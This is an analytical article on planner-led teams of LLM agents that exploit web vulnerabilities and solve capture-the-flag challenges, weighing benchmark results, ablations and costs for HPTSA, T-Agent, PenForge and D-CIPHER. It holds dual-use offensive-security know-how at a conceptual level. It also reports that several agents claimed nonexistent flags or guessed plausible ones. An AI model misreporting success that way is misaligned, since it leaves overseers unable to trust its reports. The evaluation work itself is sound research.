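# Hierarchical Teams of LLM Agents in Offensive Security Demonstrations

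## Vulnerabilities, LLM agents and planner-led teams

A hierarchical team of LLM agents is a group of AI programs in which one member, the planner, decides what to try and hands the work to the others, the executors. Each agent is a large language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, having a tool carry it out and reading the result before choosing again. Since 2024, researchers have used such teams to attack websites, practice puzzles, simulated company networks and, in a few cases, live systems. Several teams have done well, but how much of their success came from using a team is much less clear, because the same systems also had strong models, good tools, helpful documents and often several tries.

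### Flaws, exploits and tests

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets an outsider do something the owner didn't intend, such as read another customer's orders. An exploit is the input or program that takes advantage of the flaw. Once a flaw becomes public, it usually gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies it in a shared catalogue. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who must fix it, while a one-day has been publicly disclosed but is still unpatched on the target.

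An agent can identify a flaw and still fail to exploit it. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) gave agents thirty web challenges. Three involved cross-site scripting, a flaw that makes a visitor's browser run an attacker's code. The planner recognised the flaw in all three, but every attack failed because the exploit needs a browser and the agents had none. Overall, though, identifying the flaw was the bigger obstacle. The planner failed to identify the right flaw in seven challenges, whereas exploitation failed in only four of the other 23.

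In a test on known CVEs, *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that in about 57 per cent of runs the agent matched the target to the correct CVE number but could not build a working exploit. A fuller description of the flaw seems to help a great deal. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on fifteen one-day vulnerabilities in which GPT-4 succeeded 87 per cent of the time with the CVE description and 7 per cent without it. What an experimenter tells the agent beforehand therefore matters as much as any part of the agent's design.

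Two kinds of exercise supply most of the evidence. A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find weaknesses its owner can fix. The tester begins with reconnaissance (learning what machines and services exist), then scans them, exploits a weakness, gains wider privileges on the first machine, moves to others, and finally writes a report. In a capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, the attacker succeeds by recovering a hidden string, the flag. CTFs are cheap to run and easy to score, since a flag is either right or wrong. They are also easier to attack than real systems, because each one is designed to be solvable, the attacker usually knows which machine to attack, and nobody is defending it.

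### The loop of a single agent

Every model runs inside a scaffold, the program that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and rules for calling other agents. In the simplest system that Bouchari and colleagues built, the scaffold starts by sending the model a prompt that describes the task, the tools, the agent's limits and the conditions for stopping. The model replies with one action and a reason for it. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the reason, action and result to a running record, and sends the record to the model, which picks the next action. The loop ends when the agent reports a flag, gives up or reaches the experiment's cap of fifty steps.

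The agent's memory consists almost entirely of the running record, whose length is limited by the model's context window, the largest number of tokens the model can process at once. Tokens are fragments of text about as long as a short word.

### Why long attacks strain the loop

Security tools produce a lot of text. A single scan for hidden pages on a website can return thousands of tokens, and an attack may need dozens of such steps. *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined 195 failed trials with three chatbots of the day and found that the most common cause, counted 74 times, was loss of earlier context. The chatbots also focused too much on whatever they had looked at last. On one practice machine, GPT-4 found that it could upload files through one service but never connected this with a second service that displayed the same files, although the attack needed both.

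Context windows have since grown from thousands of tokens to a million in some models, which solves only the crudest form of the problem. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy of 94 per cent until the window was 40 per cent full, 78 per cent when it was 60 per cent full and 61 per cent when it was 80 per cent full. They also read 200 records of failed attacks. In 18 per cent, the agent had forgotten something it had found, such as a password. In 16 per cent it had committed too early to one line of attack, and in 12 per cent it had kept surveying without ever attacking.

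The last two failures come from poor judgement about when to switch, so a larger context window might not fix them. In one trace that Bouchari and colleagues published, a lone agent had worked out how to get past a website's input filter by step 31, but then dropped the idea and spent its remaining steps searching the site's image files for the flag. In another, the agent confirmed a usable flaw at step 9, made six unrelated guesses, then returned to the flaw and captured the flag at step 22.

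### What a planner changes

The usual remedy borrows from human testing teams, in which a lead tester keeps track of the overall picture and junior testers handle the details. The planner keeps the goal and a list of what the team has tried, and it gives an executor one task, such as examining a login page. The executor starts with an empty record, works through its own loop, and sends back a short report. If an attack takes ten tasks and each produces 20,000 tokens of actions and output, a single agent ends up carrying 200,000 tokens. A planner that reads a 300-token report on each task carries 3,000, plus its own notes.

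Fresh context also allows for specialists, which are executors given their own prompt, documents, tools or code for one kind of task. For example, an executor that only handles databases needs no instructions about anything else.

The team then handles failure at two levels. An executor whose action fails can correct it and retry, up to some limit. If the task still fails, the executor reports back to the planner, which can assign an agent to try a different approach. The hope is that the planner will abandon a failed approach more easily because it did not carry out the steps itself. However, three of the five systems behind the 200 failed attacks that Deng and colleagues reviewed in 2026 were multi-agent designs, so forgetting and early commitment also occur in teams.

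Other teams divide the work differently. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls planner-led teams "centralized" and compares them with independent agents, which work in parallel without communicating while an aggregator collects their outputs. This comes close to giving one agent several tries. In "decentralized" teams, the agents exchange messages over several rounds until they reach a consensus, and related designs use a vote. Voting suits questions with one answer that most agents can reach, but it suits attacks less well because four agents that missed the way in can outvote the one that found it.

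A fixed pipeline also divides the work, but its designer sets the order in advance, from reconnaissance to analysis to exploitation. The fixed order makes behaviour more stable, but it poorly suits attacks in which the tester must return to reconnaissance after capturing a new password. Peng and colleagues point out that without a way to step back, one early mistake spoils everything after it.

### What a team costs

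A report is shorter than the work it describes, so something goes missing. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, put this in terms of information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M a message written from that context. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. The reasoning is simple. Anyone who holds C could write the message M for themselves and then decide exactly as its reader would, so the best possible decision from C is never worse than the best possible decision from M.

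The inequality assumes a reader that makes full use of C, and the accuracy figures above show that models do not. When a crowded context window degrades what a single agent can use, that agent is no longer guaranteed to do better than one working from a good summary. Tran and Kiela concede this, and the case for planner-led teams in long attacks mostly depends on it. Their experiments used question answering, where all the evidence is available from the start, whereas executors in an attack collect new evidence as they work. Even so, a single agent that had run the same commands and kept all the output in usable form would have at least as much information as a planner reading reports.

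Reports can also be wrong. Peng and colleagues tested thirteen attack systems, some of them single agents, and eight reported a nonexistent flag on at least one challenge. In a team, a planner that receives such a report can treat the job as finished. A planner's error may be worse, since every executor then works on the wrong thing.

Coordination can also make teams more expensive to run. Kim and colleagues put the coordination overhead of centralized teams at 285 per cent relative to a single agent on six general benchmarks. But adding agents does not always raise the cost. When Bouchari and colleagues added a planner and an evaluator (an agent that vets each action beforehand) to a single executor running on GPT-5, the average cost per challenge fell from $0.90 to $0.59 because the agents wasted fewer steps, while the average time rose from 337 seconds to 926.

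### From PentestGPT to autonomous agents

PentestGPT, released in 2023, already had much of this design. One model session kept a tree of tasks and chose the next one, a second, started afresh for each task, wrote the instructions, and a third condensed the results. A human ran the suggested commands and pasted back the output. In an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its contribution, Deng and colleagues took out the session that kept the tree. The system then completed only 53.6 per cent as many sub-tasks as the full version, fewer than GPT-4 completed without the scaffold. It is less clear how much the human contributed. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) points to a demonstration in which the operator worked out unaided that a firewall was blocking a tool. From 2023 into 2024, researchers removed the need for a human to pass along commands and output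 by giving models direct access to scanners and command lines. They then split the work among agents when long records began to degrade the models' reasoning. In 2024, HPTSA was the first planner-led team to show results in exploiting vulnerabilities. According to He and colleagues, the newest systems, from 2025 on, learn by reinforcement, with a captured flag as the reward.

### Repeated attempts and fair comparisons

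Agents behave differently from run to run, so researchers often let them try a task several times. Pass at k is the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. If every attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent that succeeds one time in five has p = 0.2. The probability that it fails five times in a row is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so its pass at 5 is about 67 per cent. This figure is higher than 20 per cent only because the agent has had more attempts.

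Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes the formula too generous when someone feeds it an average. The single GPT-5 executor in Bouchari and colleagues' experiment won 45 of 90 runs, three on each of thirty challenges. With p = 0.5 and k = 3 the formula predicts about 26 challenges solved at least once. The true figure was 19, because the agent solved twelve challenges every time and eleven never. PentestGPT's headline results rest on the same kind of count. Deng and colleagues treated a machine as solved if one trial in five succeeded, and their table for ten machines on the training site HackTheBox shows 17 successes in 50 trials, spread over five machines. (Elsewhere the paper gives the total as four, and as six.)

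Extra attempts, a newer model or better tools can make a team look better than it is. With the scaffold unchanged, Bouchari and colleagues' lone executor solved 9 challenges on GPT-4.1 and 19 on GPT-5. In their 2026 study, Deng and colleagues raised PentestGPT from 27 to 38 per cent on 104 web challenges just by supplying missing tool documentation and usage instructions. The relevant measure for teams is multi-agent uplift, the gain from using several agents instead of one with the same model, tools and budget. Measuring it requires a matched-budget comparison, in which each system may spend the same amount of tokens, money or time.

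Exact matching is seldom possible, because two systems can use the same number of tokens but different amounts of time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, lists six resources to account for: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, independent samples and calls to outside tools. An experimenter declares in advance which of these to match. A team then gets credit for a gain only over a baseline that used at least as much of those resources, and a baseline that used no more and did as well or better rules the gain out. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examines a set of debate experiments, none of them an attack on a computer system, in which the choice of baseline changes whether debate appears to help. A debate among five agents averaged 71.5 per cent, compared with 67.0 for one run of a single model, but a majority vote over the five agents' first answers, taken before any debate,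 scored 74.7. Choosing the right answer is even easier for a lone attacker with budget to spare, because a correct flag can be verified without a vote.

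## HPTSA: a planner and specialists against fourteen web vulnerabilities

HPTSA, the planner-led team of 2024, grew out of a single agent's failure to exploit most vulnerabilities without a description of them. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) used 91 lines of code to connect GPT-4 to a browser, a command line, web search and a file editor, and tested it on fifteen published flaws in open-source software. Given five attempts at each flaw, the agent exploited thirteen with the CVE description (the 87 per cent quoted earlier) and one without it (the 7 per cent). With the description, 40 per cent of its attempts succeeded. Nine other models exploited none of the flaws, and neither did ZAP or Metasploit, two open-source tools widely used by penetration testers.

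Without the descriptions, GPT-4 had identified the right flaw in five of the fifteen cases but exploited only one. Judging by the traces, it probably missed the other ten because it would list several possible kinds of attack, choose one, and spend the rest of the attempt on variations of it. It also took slightly fewer actions on average without the description than with it (21.3 against 24.3), although it had to find the flaw as well as exploit it. Fang and colleagues suspected that the size of the context window was partly to blame, and suggested adding a planner and subagents.

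### Three layers

Two months later the same group published such a design in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). They called it HPTSA, for "hierarchical planning and task-specific agents". The planner explores the website it is given, decides which kinds of flaw to look for and on which pages, and passes these instructions to a second agent, the team manager.

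The manager chooses a specialist for each job and collects the information from its run. It can then send the same specialist back with more detailed instructions or pass one specialist's findings to another. The planner and the manager decide when to abandon a kind of attack, which is meant to counter a single agent's tendency to stick with one idea.

There are six specialists. Four of them each handle one kind of flaw:

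- cross-site scripting;
- SQL injection, in which a site mistakenly passes a visitor's input to its database as a command;
- cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker's page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request that the user never intended;
- server-side template injection, in which the program that builds the site's pages runs a visitor's input as code.

The fifth operates the ZAP scanner and the sixth is a generalist. All six can control a browser and use a command line and file tools. Their prompts follow one template, adapted to each kind of flaw. The researchers also gave each agent five or six documents they had gathered by hand from the web. Web page code made up most of the tokens, so the scaffold strips out images, styling and other irrelevant parts before an agent reads a page.

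### One attack in outline

The published trace concerns flusity-CMS, a program for managing websites that had two of the tested flaws. One was a cross-site scripting flaw in a gallery add-on. The other was a request-forgery flaw in the menu editor, which was also among the fifteen flaws in the one-day study.

A supervisor (the trace doesn't separate the planner from the team manager) first called the cross-site scripting specialist with general instructions. The specialist made three runs. In the first, it logged in but got no further than listing ideas. In the second, it planted a script in a post, which exploited a real flaw but not the one in the CVE record. In the third, it explored more of the menus and exploited the gallery flaw. The SQL specialist then failed in all three of its runs. The request-forgery specialist went last, with the narrower task of examining the menus and actions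 in the administration area. Its first run exploited the menu flaw, and the other two produced attacks that did not work.

Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that the supervisor combines what it learns from different specialists, and the narrower final instruction supports that interpretation. But this trace includes nine specialist runs, and the first success came on one specialist's third try, so repetition alone might have produced it. HPTSA's pass at 1 therefore already includes several attempts by its executors.

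### Fourteen targets, seventy runs

The fourteen flaws are all in open-source web applications that the researchers could copy into a sandbox, and each has a clear test of success. Their CVE entries date from 1 February to 15 May 2024. Eight are of medium severity, four high and two critical. Nine are cross-site scripting, SQL injection or request-forgery flaws, so most of the targets had a dedicated specialist. To score a run, the researchers read its trace and checked whether the agents had taken the steps needed to exploit the flaw.

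In the current version of the paper, HPTSA has a pass at 1 of 18 per cent and a pass at 5 of 42 per cent. These are 4.3 and 2.0 times the scores of the single agent from the one-day study, again run without vulnerability descriptions. ZAP and Metasploit again found nothing, and HPTSA exploited nothing when it ran on either of two open-weight models instead of GPT-4.

These published figures are rates and ratios, but the counts behind them are fairly easy to infer. Fourteen targets with five attempts each make 70 runs. Thirteen successes for HPTSA and three for the single agent would give rates of 18.6 and 4.3 per cent, and a ratio of 4.3. For pass at 5, six targets exploited by HPTSA and three by the single agent would give HPTSA a rate of 42.9 per cent, twice the single agent's. The result for HPTSA without the hierarchy is consistent with one success in 70 runs.

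If HPTSA's attempts had been independent, each with an 18 per cent chance, the formula for repeated attempts would give

1 − 0.82^5 ≈ 0.63,

or about nine targets out of fourteen. The team solved six. Its thirteen successes must therefore have clustered, at a little over two in every five attempts on the targets it could solve, while eight targets defeated it every time. More attempts at those eight might have achieved little. The single agent looks different: three successes on three targets means that it never solved the same target twice.

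HPTSA solved six of the fourteen targets and the single agent solved three, which is weak evidence that HPTSA is better. Both systems faced the same targets, so only the targets on which they differed can distinguish them. The evidence is strongest if HPTSA solved the single agent's three targets and three more. Even then, if the two systems were equally good, all three differences would favor the same system one time in four. With less overlap between the solved targets, the evidence is weaker still. The individual runs favor HPTSA more strongly, with 13 successes against 3 in 70 runs each. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that wide only once or twice in a hundred, but the clustering described above shows that runs on the same target are not independent. HPTSA was probably better on these targets, but fourteen are too few to show by how much, or whether the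 advantage would carry over to others.

The difference in cost is too small to explain the gap. An average HPTSA run cost $4.39 at the prices of the time, about a quarter more than the single agent's $3.52 in the one-day study, where the agent was given descriptions and the set of flaws was partly different. Fang and colleagues divide $4.39 by the 18 per cent success rate to get about $24 per exploit. They compare this with $75 for a human expert, an estimate that assumes an hour and a half of work at $50 an hour.

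The headline success rate has also fallen. The first version of the paper reported 53 per cent at five attempts and 33.3 per cent at one, although its cost section already used 18 per cent. Its text gave the number of vulnerabilities as fifteen, but its tables listed fourteen. Dropping one target cannot explain the whole fall in the five-attempt rate. Fifty-three per cent of fifteen is eight, and removing one solved target would leave seven out of fourteen, so at least one more target must have changed from solved to unsolved.

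### Specialists, documents and hierarchy

The two ablations in the paper's first version come closest to showing what made HPTSA work. One replaced the specialists with a single generic security agent, and pass at 1 fell from 33.3 to about 8 per cent. The other kept the specialists but removed their documents, and pass at 1 again fell to about a quarter of the full system's level. At five attempts, the paper reports drops of 27 and 20 per cent. If these are percentage points, the reduced systems exploited four and five of the fifteen targets, compared with eight for the full system.

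Without documents, the complete team did barely better per attempt than a single agent, which succeeded about 7 per cent of the time in that version of the paper, 4.5 times less often than HPTSA. The published description of the single agent mentions no such documents either. Over five attempts, the team without documents kept a small lead, succeeding on five targets to the single agent's three. Much of HPTSA's advantage per attempt may therefore come from documents that a single agent could also have used, rather than from teamwork. Testing a single agent with all the documents and the same budget would settle this, but Fang and colleagues do not report such a test.

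The current version adds a third ablation, which removes the hierarchy but keeps the specialists and documents. By the inferred counts, this variant succeeded about once in 70 runs, compared with thirteen times for the full system and three for the single agent. This is the paper's best evidence that coordination mattered. Removing the hierarchy, the specialists or the documents reduces performance to roughly the level of a single agent, so the parts seem to depend on one another, and the ablations don't establish that each makes a separate contribution. The result also doesn't show that every agent needs a planner, and in some later controlled comparisons, adding one did not help.

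### Two targets that HPTSA could not exploit

One of HPTSA's failures was on alf.io, a ticket-reservation system that reveals information it shouldn't when a visitor requests a particular address. Neither the website nor the public documentation mentions that address, so HPTSA never found it. The single agent in the one-day study exploited the same CVE with the help of its description, so for this flaw the description was more useful than a planner and six specialists.

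The other was an SQL injection flaw in an administration page published by Sourcecodester, a site that distributes free source code. The route to this page was also hard to discover, and the page had no visible input fields to draw the agents' attention. Fang and colleagues suggest making specialists work on specified pages and search more systematically for hidden ones. Both failures happened during exploration. A better division of labour helps a team try more kinds of attack on the pages it knows about, but does not by itself reveal a page that nothing links to.

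### What "zero-day" means here

All the flaws in HPTSA's test had CVE numbers and published descriptions, so by the usual definition they were no longer zero-days. Fang and colleagues define a zero-day as a flaw unknown to whoever deploys the system, and note that usage varies. They withheld the descriptions from the agents, so the agents had to find the flaws themselves, which is a large part of what a zero-day attacker does.

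The experiment did not test the rest of that attacker's work. The researchers picked each target because it had a flaw that they could reproduce, whereas someone hunting for new flaws may spend weeks on software that has none. A 42 per cent success rate on targets known to be vulnerable is therefore weak evidence of how many new flaws the same system would find per hundred websites. The sandboxed copies also had nobody defending them.

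In the flusity-CMS trace, the agents log in with credentials that the researchers supplied, and both flaws they exploited involve the administration area. An outsider would first have to steal or guess a password. The researchers have not released HPTSA's code, so others cannot rerun the system on new targets or with a different mix of parts.

Even when a flaw's description is withheld, a model might recall the flaw from a CVE entry it read during training instead of discovering it, a problem known as training-data leakage. HPTSA's test addresses this by using flaws published after the model's training data ends. OpenAI gives that date as December 2023, two months before the first CVE entry. The researchers also checked that the agents did not look the flaws up online. In the one-day study, eleven of the fifteen flaws postdated the model's cutoff. GPT-4 exploited nine of those eleven and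 all four of the older ones, too small a difference to show that memory helped.

Dates are a good but imperfect safeguard against leakage. People sometimes discuss a flaw in public before its CVE entry appears, and a model may know of older flaws in the same program. The protection also expires, since a model trained a year later may have seen everything. Leakage can be large. He and colleagues describe a capture-the-flag benchmark, CTFusion, whose developers detected 71 cases of memorisation and saw success drop by 29 per cent after removing them.

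### CVE-Bench and a second version of the team

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), a larger test from the same laboratory, contains 40 web flaws of critical severity, all published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. Setting up each flaw and reproducing its exploit took 5 to 24 person-hours. An automatic grader checks whether the agent has achieved any of eight outcomes, such as reading a secret table, logging in as administrator or making the site unresponsive. The agent receives the published description of the flaw in the one-day setting but not in the "zero-day" setting.

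The scoring is more generous than HPTSA's in that an agent may succeed through a flaw other than the one in the CVE entry. AutoGPT, a general-purpose single agent that plans and criticises its own steps, broke into a payroll program through its login form, although the description was of a different and harder flaw. This helps explain why AutoGPT did better without descriptions than with them.

The test included HPTSA's successor, T-Agent, which has a supervisor and teams of specialists. The other two systems were AutoGPT and Cy-Agent, a single agent built for capture-the-flag challenges. All three ran on GPT-4o with a limit of 30 iterations. The published rates conflict. The results section of Zhu and colleagues puts the best rate at 13 per cent without descriptions and 25 per cent with them, but their introduction gives 13 per cent as the rate with descriptions. *PenForge* (Huang, Shi and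 colleagues, 2026), which takes its baselines from the benchmark, gives the zero-day rates as follows.

| System | Pass at 1 | Pass at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| T-Agent (team) | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| AutoGPT (single agent) | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| Cy-Agent (single agent) | 1.0% | 2.5% |

By these figures, T-Agent and AutoGPT each exploited four of the 40 targets. T-Agent was more reliable, succeeding in about sixteen of 200 runs compared with six for AutoGPT. On the targets it could solve, it succeeded in four of every five attempts. It was also more expensive, at $1.70 a task compared with $0.80 for AutoGPT and $0.60 for Cy-Agent, and it used more than four times as many input tokens as Cy-Agent. In a talk on *CVE-Bench*, Daniel Kang, who co-wrote both the HPTSA and CVE-Bench papers, contrasted the rate of about 10 per cent with roughly 60 per cent in the group's earlier results, and concluded that the choice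 of vulnerabilities can greatly affect the success rate.

Much of T-Agent's performance is due to sqlmap, a program that finds and exploits SQL injection flaws automatically, which its SQL specialist could use. HPTSA did not have sqlmap because the program's slow timing tests exceeded a ten-minute limit in OpenAI's software. Database access made up 68 per cent of T-Agent's zero-day successes and none of AutoGPT's. Having the tool was not enough, since Cy-Agent also tried sqlmap on most targets, with little success. A specialist with good instructions may have used it better, which would be a benefit of specialisation, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of dividing the work among agents.

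A planner can also hinder its specialists. On a billing system, T-Agent's SQL specialists used sqlmap to confirm a flaw and reported it to the supervisor, which then told them to continue by hand. Twelve attempts failed before the supervisor changed its instructions and sqlmap extracted the data. An agent working alone with the same output might have kept using sqlmap.

The grader also had faults. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) applies a checklist to CVE-Bench and reports that this reduced the overestimation of performance by 33 per cent. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the faults. For one kind of SQL injection, the grader looked for a telltale command in the database log without checking that the database had executed it. Another task required the agent to make the website send a request to a forbidden server,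 but the agent could pass by contacting the server directly. Later versions of the benchmark fix both faults. Fan and colleagues fixed a third, in which changes that WordPress makes to its database at start-up could count as a successful attack.

### PenForge's temporary specialists

HPTSA's designers chose its six specialists in advance, so the generalist handles any flaw outside their fields. In PenForge, by Huang and colleagues, the planner creates specialists during the attack instead. It first maps the site's addresses, reads its pages and retrieves background knowledge through Perplexity, an AI search service. It then ranks the likely kinds of attack and has a language model write a script that launches a new agent for the top-ranked one. The script contains a role, advice, constraints and whatever the planner has learned about the target. If this specialist fails, the planner reads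 a summary of its actions, revises the ranking and creates another specialist.

PenForge exploited 12 of the 40 CVE-Bench targets in the zero-day setting, with a pass@1 of 20.5 per cent, compared with four targets and 8 per cent for T-Agent. Huang and colleagues present this as a threefold improvement in the state of the art. But PenForge ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the T-Agent figures are the benchmark's own results with GPT-4o. Without a run of T-Agent on Claude or PenForge on GPT-4o, the effect of the design can't be separated from that of the model. Testing PenForge's central idea would also require an ablation with ready-made specialists, and there is none.

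Leakage is harder to exclude in PenForge's test than in HPTSA's. The version of Claude it used dates from February 2025, at least eight months after the flaws became public, and the planner could query a search service while it worked. The planner wasn't given the application's name, but a page often reveals it. Four of the twelve successes were also of the forbidden-server kind that early versions of the grader could wrongly count as successes. These problems make "three times better" a poor estimate of what temporary specialists contribute, though they don't show that PenForge's successes were false.

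### The same models with and without a team

Fan and colleagues come closer to a fair test, though they mainly study a single agent that rewrites its own scaffold after each failure. As baselines, they ran T-Agent and Cy-Agent on the same four open-weight models, in the same sandbox with the same installed software, on a corrected version of CVE-Bench. They also ran a minimal single agent. The table gives the percentage of the 40 targets that each system exploited within four attempts. The minimal agent's figures are estimates from sixteen runs.

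| Model | Cy-Agent, zero-day | Minimal agent, zero-day | T-Agent, zero-day | Cy-Agent, one-day | Minimal agent, one-day | T-Agent, one-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.0 | 14.7 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 24.8 | 20.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22.5 | 19.8 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 34.5 | 37.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 17.5 | 16.9 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 24.6 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.5 | 15.0 | 22.5 | 20.0 | 24.2 | 22.5 |

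T-Agent beats Cy-Agent in all eight comparisons. Without descriptions, it leads by one target on two models, two on a third and five on Kimi-K2.5. Any one of these gaps could be luck, but their consistency is some evidence that the team helps. T-Agent's average lead over the minimal agent is about seven percentage points without descriptions but only about one with them, and with descriptions the minimal agent does better on two of the four models. The larger lead without descriptions fits the original argument for HPTSA, that a team helps most when the agents must search for the flaw. The results also show how much the apparent gain from teamwork depends on which single agent is the baseline.

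Budgets were probably unequal here too. Each system had a limit of 30 steps, but one supervisor step can trigger a series of actions by a specialist, and T-Agent had used far more tokens than Cy-Agent in the original test. The model mattered at least as much as the scaffold. Moving T-Agent from DeepSeek-V3.1 to Kimi-K2.5 doubled its zero-day rate, a larger gain than the team produced on any model. Newer models have since scored much higher without a purpose-built team. Fan and colleagues cite a 90 per cent zero-day rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, though this was on 34 of the 40 tasks and used the benchmark's original version, which had a more lenient grader.

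## D-CIPHER: a planner and executors in capture-the-flag challenges

HPTSA's fourteen targets were too few to show how much its planner contributed. Udeshi, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested *D-CIPHER*, a planner-led team, on 290 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, and also ran it without the planner on 200 of them. Its design imitates the human teams that enter CTF competitions. Besides the planner and executors, it has an auto-prompter, an agent that looks over the challenge first and writes the planner's opening prompt.

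### One run, on a file of numbers

One published example is an easy forensics challenge from 2023, worth 50 points on a scale that runs to 500. The solver gets a text file of numbers that look random and a note saying that the sender insists the file is a QR code.

The auto-prompter can explore for five rounds, each consisting of an action and its result. For this challenge, it wrote a prompt that described the file and proposed studying the structure of the numbers, treating them as a grid, drawing the QR code and decoding it. This prompt replaces a fixed template containing the challenge's description and some general tips. The scaffold shuts the auto-prompter down after it writes the prompt.

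The planner starts from the new prompt and is not told that another agent wrote it. It runs a few commands itself, then delegates one task. The scaffold pauses the planner and starts an executor with an empty history, giving it only the task, the challenge details and advice on tools for that category of challenge. The executor can work for up to 100 rounds. Its context includes all its earlier reasoning but, to keep it short, only its last five actions and results. When the executor finishes, it returns a summary, which is all the planner receives of its work.

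In the QR example, the planner first delegated two simple examinations of the file. It used the summary that came back to work out the remaining steps, converting the numbers and reading off the flag, and delegated those too. A run ends when the planner submits the right flag, gives up or reaches 30 rounds, or when the agents have together spent $3.

All the agents can run commands in the same Linux container, but the planner lacks three tools that the executors have, one for creating files and two for turning compiled programs back into readable code. Udeshi and colleagues withheld them so that the planner could explore the challenge without trying to solve it alone. This discourages the planner from solving the challenge but doesn't prevent it, since the planner can still create files from the command line. Only the planner can submit a flag or abandon the challenge.

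Starting each executor with an empty history helps it concentrate but also causes repeated work. On one cryptography challenge, each new executor had to reread files that an earlier one had read, which eventually led to errors. EnIGMA, an earlier single agent from an overlapping group of researchers, solved that challenge by refining one script over several attempts. On a reverse-engineering challenge, however, D-CIPHER's planner passed each executor's findings to the next and the team captured the flag, while EnIGMA guessed at plausible flags and failed.

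### What the planner added

The 290 challenges come from three sets. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) provides 200 from New York University's annual competition, covering 2017 to 2023. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) provides 40 from four professional-level competitions. The other 50, from HackTheBox, cover only cryptography and reverse engineering. Udeshi and colleagues developed D-CIPHER on 55 separate challenges, which helps avoid tuning it to the test set.

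The table shows the percentage of NYU CTF Bench that each system solved, with the number of challenges in brackets. The plain agent is the benchmark's own single-agent system.

| System | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-CIPHER, full system | 19.0 (38) | 10.5 (21) | 6.5 (13) |
| D-CIPHER without planner | 14.0 (28) | 9.0 (18) | not tested |
| D-CIPHER without auto-prompter | 22.0 (44) | 9.5 (19) | not tested |
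| EnIGMA | 13.5 (27) | 9.5 (19) | 7.0 (14) |
| Plain agent | 13.0 (26) | 6.0 (12) | 6.0 (12) |

The first two rows both include the auto-prompter, so the difference between them is the planner's effect. It is 5 percentage points with Claude, or ten challenges out of 200, and three challenges with GPT-4o. There is no such comparison for GPT-4 Turbo, with which the full team solved one fewer challenge than EnIGMA.

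Udeshi and colleagues report no repeated runs or margins of error. When they lowered GPT-4o's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, from 1.0 to 0.95, the team solved three fewer challenges. They suggest that the higher temperature makes the model more creative, but two runs at the same temperature might well differ by three. If so, chance could also account for the planner's entire contribution with GPT-4o, which was three challenges.

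The ten-challenge gain with Claude is harder to attribute to chance. The strength of the evidence depends on how many challenges both setups solved, which the paper doesn't report. If the full system solved the lone executor's 28 and ten more, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 500 times. If it gained twenty challenges and lost ten, the probability would be about one in ten. The full system also solved more challenges in five of the six categories and tied in the sixth (web), so the gain doesn't depend on a single category. The planner probably helped Claude, but by an uncertain amount.

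The scoring slightly favours the team because it doesn't penalise lost reports, an ordinary drawback of teamwork. A challenge counts as solved if the correct flag appears anywhere in the agents' conversations, even if an executor finds it and never tells the planner.

The auto-prompter's value is doubtful. Without it, the team on Claude solved six more challenges on NYU CTF Bench, one fewer on Cybench and the same number on HackTheBox. The gain on NYU CTF Bench came from binary exploitation (attacking flaws in compiled programs), where the number solved rose from five to eleven. Udeshi and colleagues examined five of these challenges. In three, the auto-prompter had misled the planner or given it nothing useful. In the other two, it had described broadly the right attack, but the planner failed anyway. Their abstract reports scores of 22.0 per cent on NYU CTF Bench, achieved without the auto-prompter,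 and 22.5 per cent on Cybench, achieved with it.

A strong planner did not make up for a weak executor. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, replaced Sonnet as executor, the score fell from 19.0 to 13.0 per cent, slightly below that of a lone Sonnet executor. With GPT-4o as planner, switching to a smaller executor lowered the score from 10.5 to 6.5 per cent. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash did no worse with a weaker executor, and it was solving just five or six challenges in 200. The paper doesn't test a weak planner with strong executors, which would have helped to show which role matters more.

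Adding the planner doubled the average cost of a solved challenge with GPT-4o, from $0.11 to $0.22, and raised it from $0.36 to $0.52 with Claude. These averages exclude failed runs, which usually cost far more. Across all runs, the full system on Claude averaged $2.06. Both versions had the same $3 limit, but the comparison does not match their budgets, because a lone executor that gave up early could have used the remaining money for another attempt. It is unknown how many of the ten extra challenges a second attempt would have solved.

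### The larger gap to EnIGMA

In their survey, He and colleagues attribute the whole 5.5-point gap between D-CIPHER and EnIGMA to the three-agent design. But the two systems also differ in their tooling. EnIGMA has interactive tools, better support for reading and editing files, and a second model that summarises long command output, while D-CIPHER's tools are more basic.

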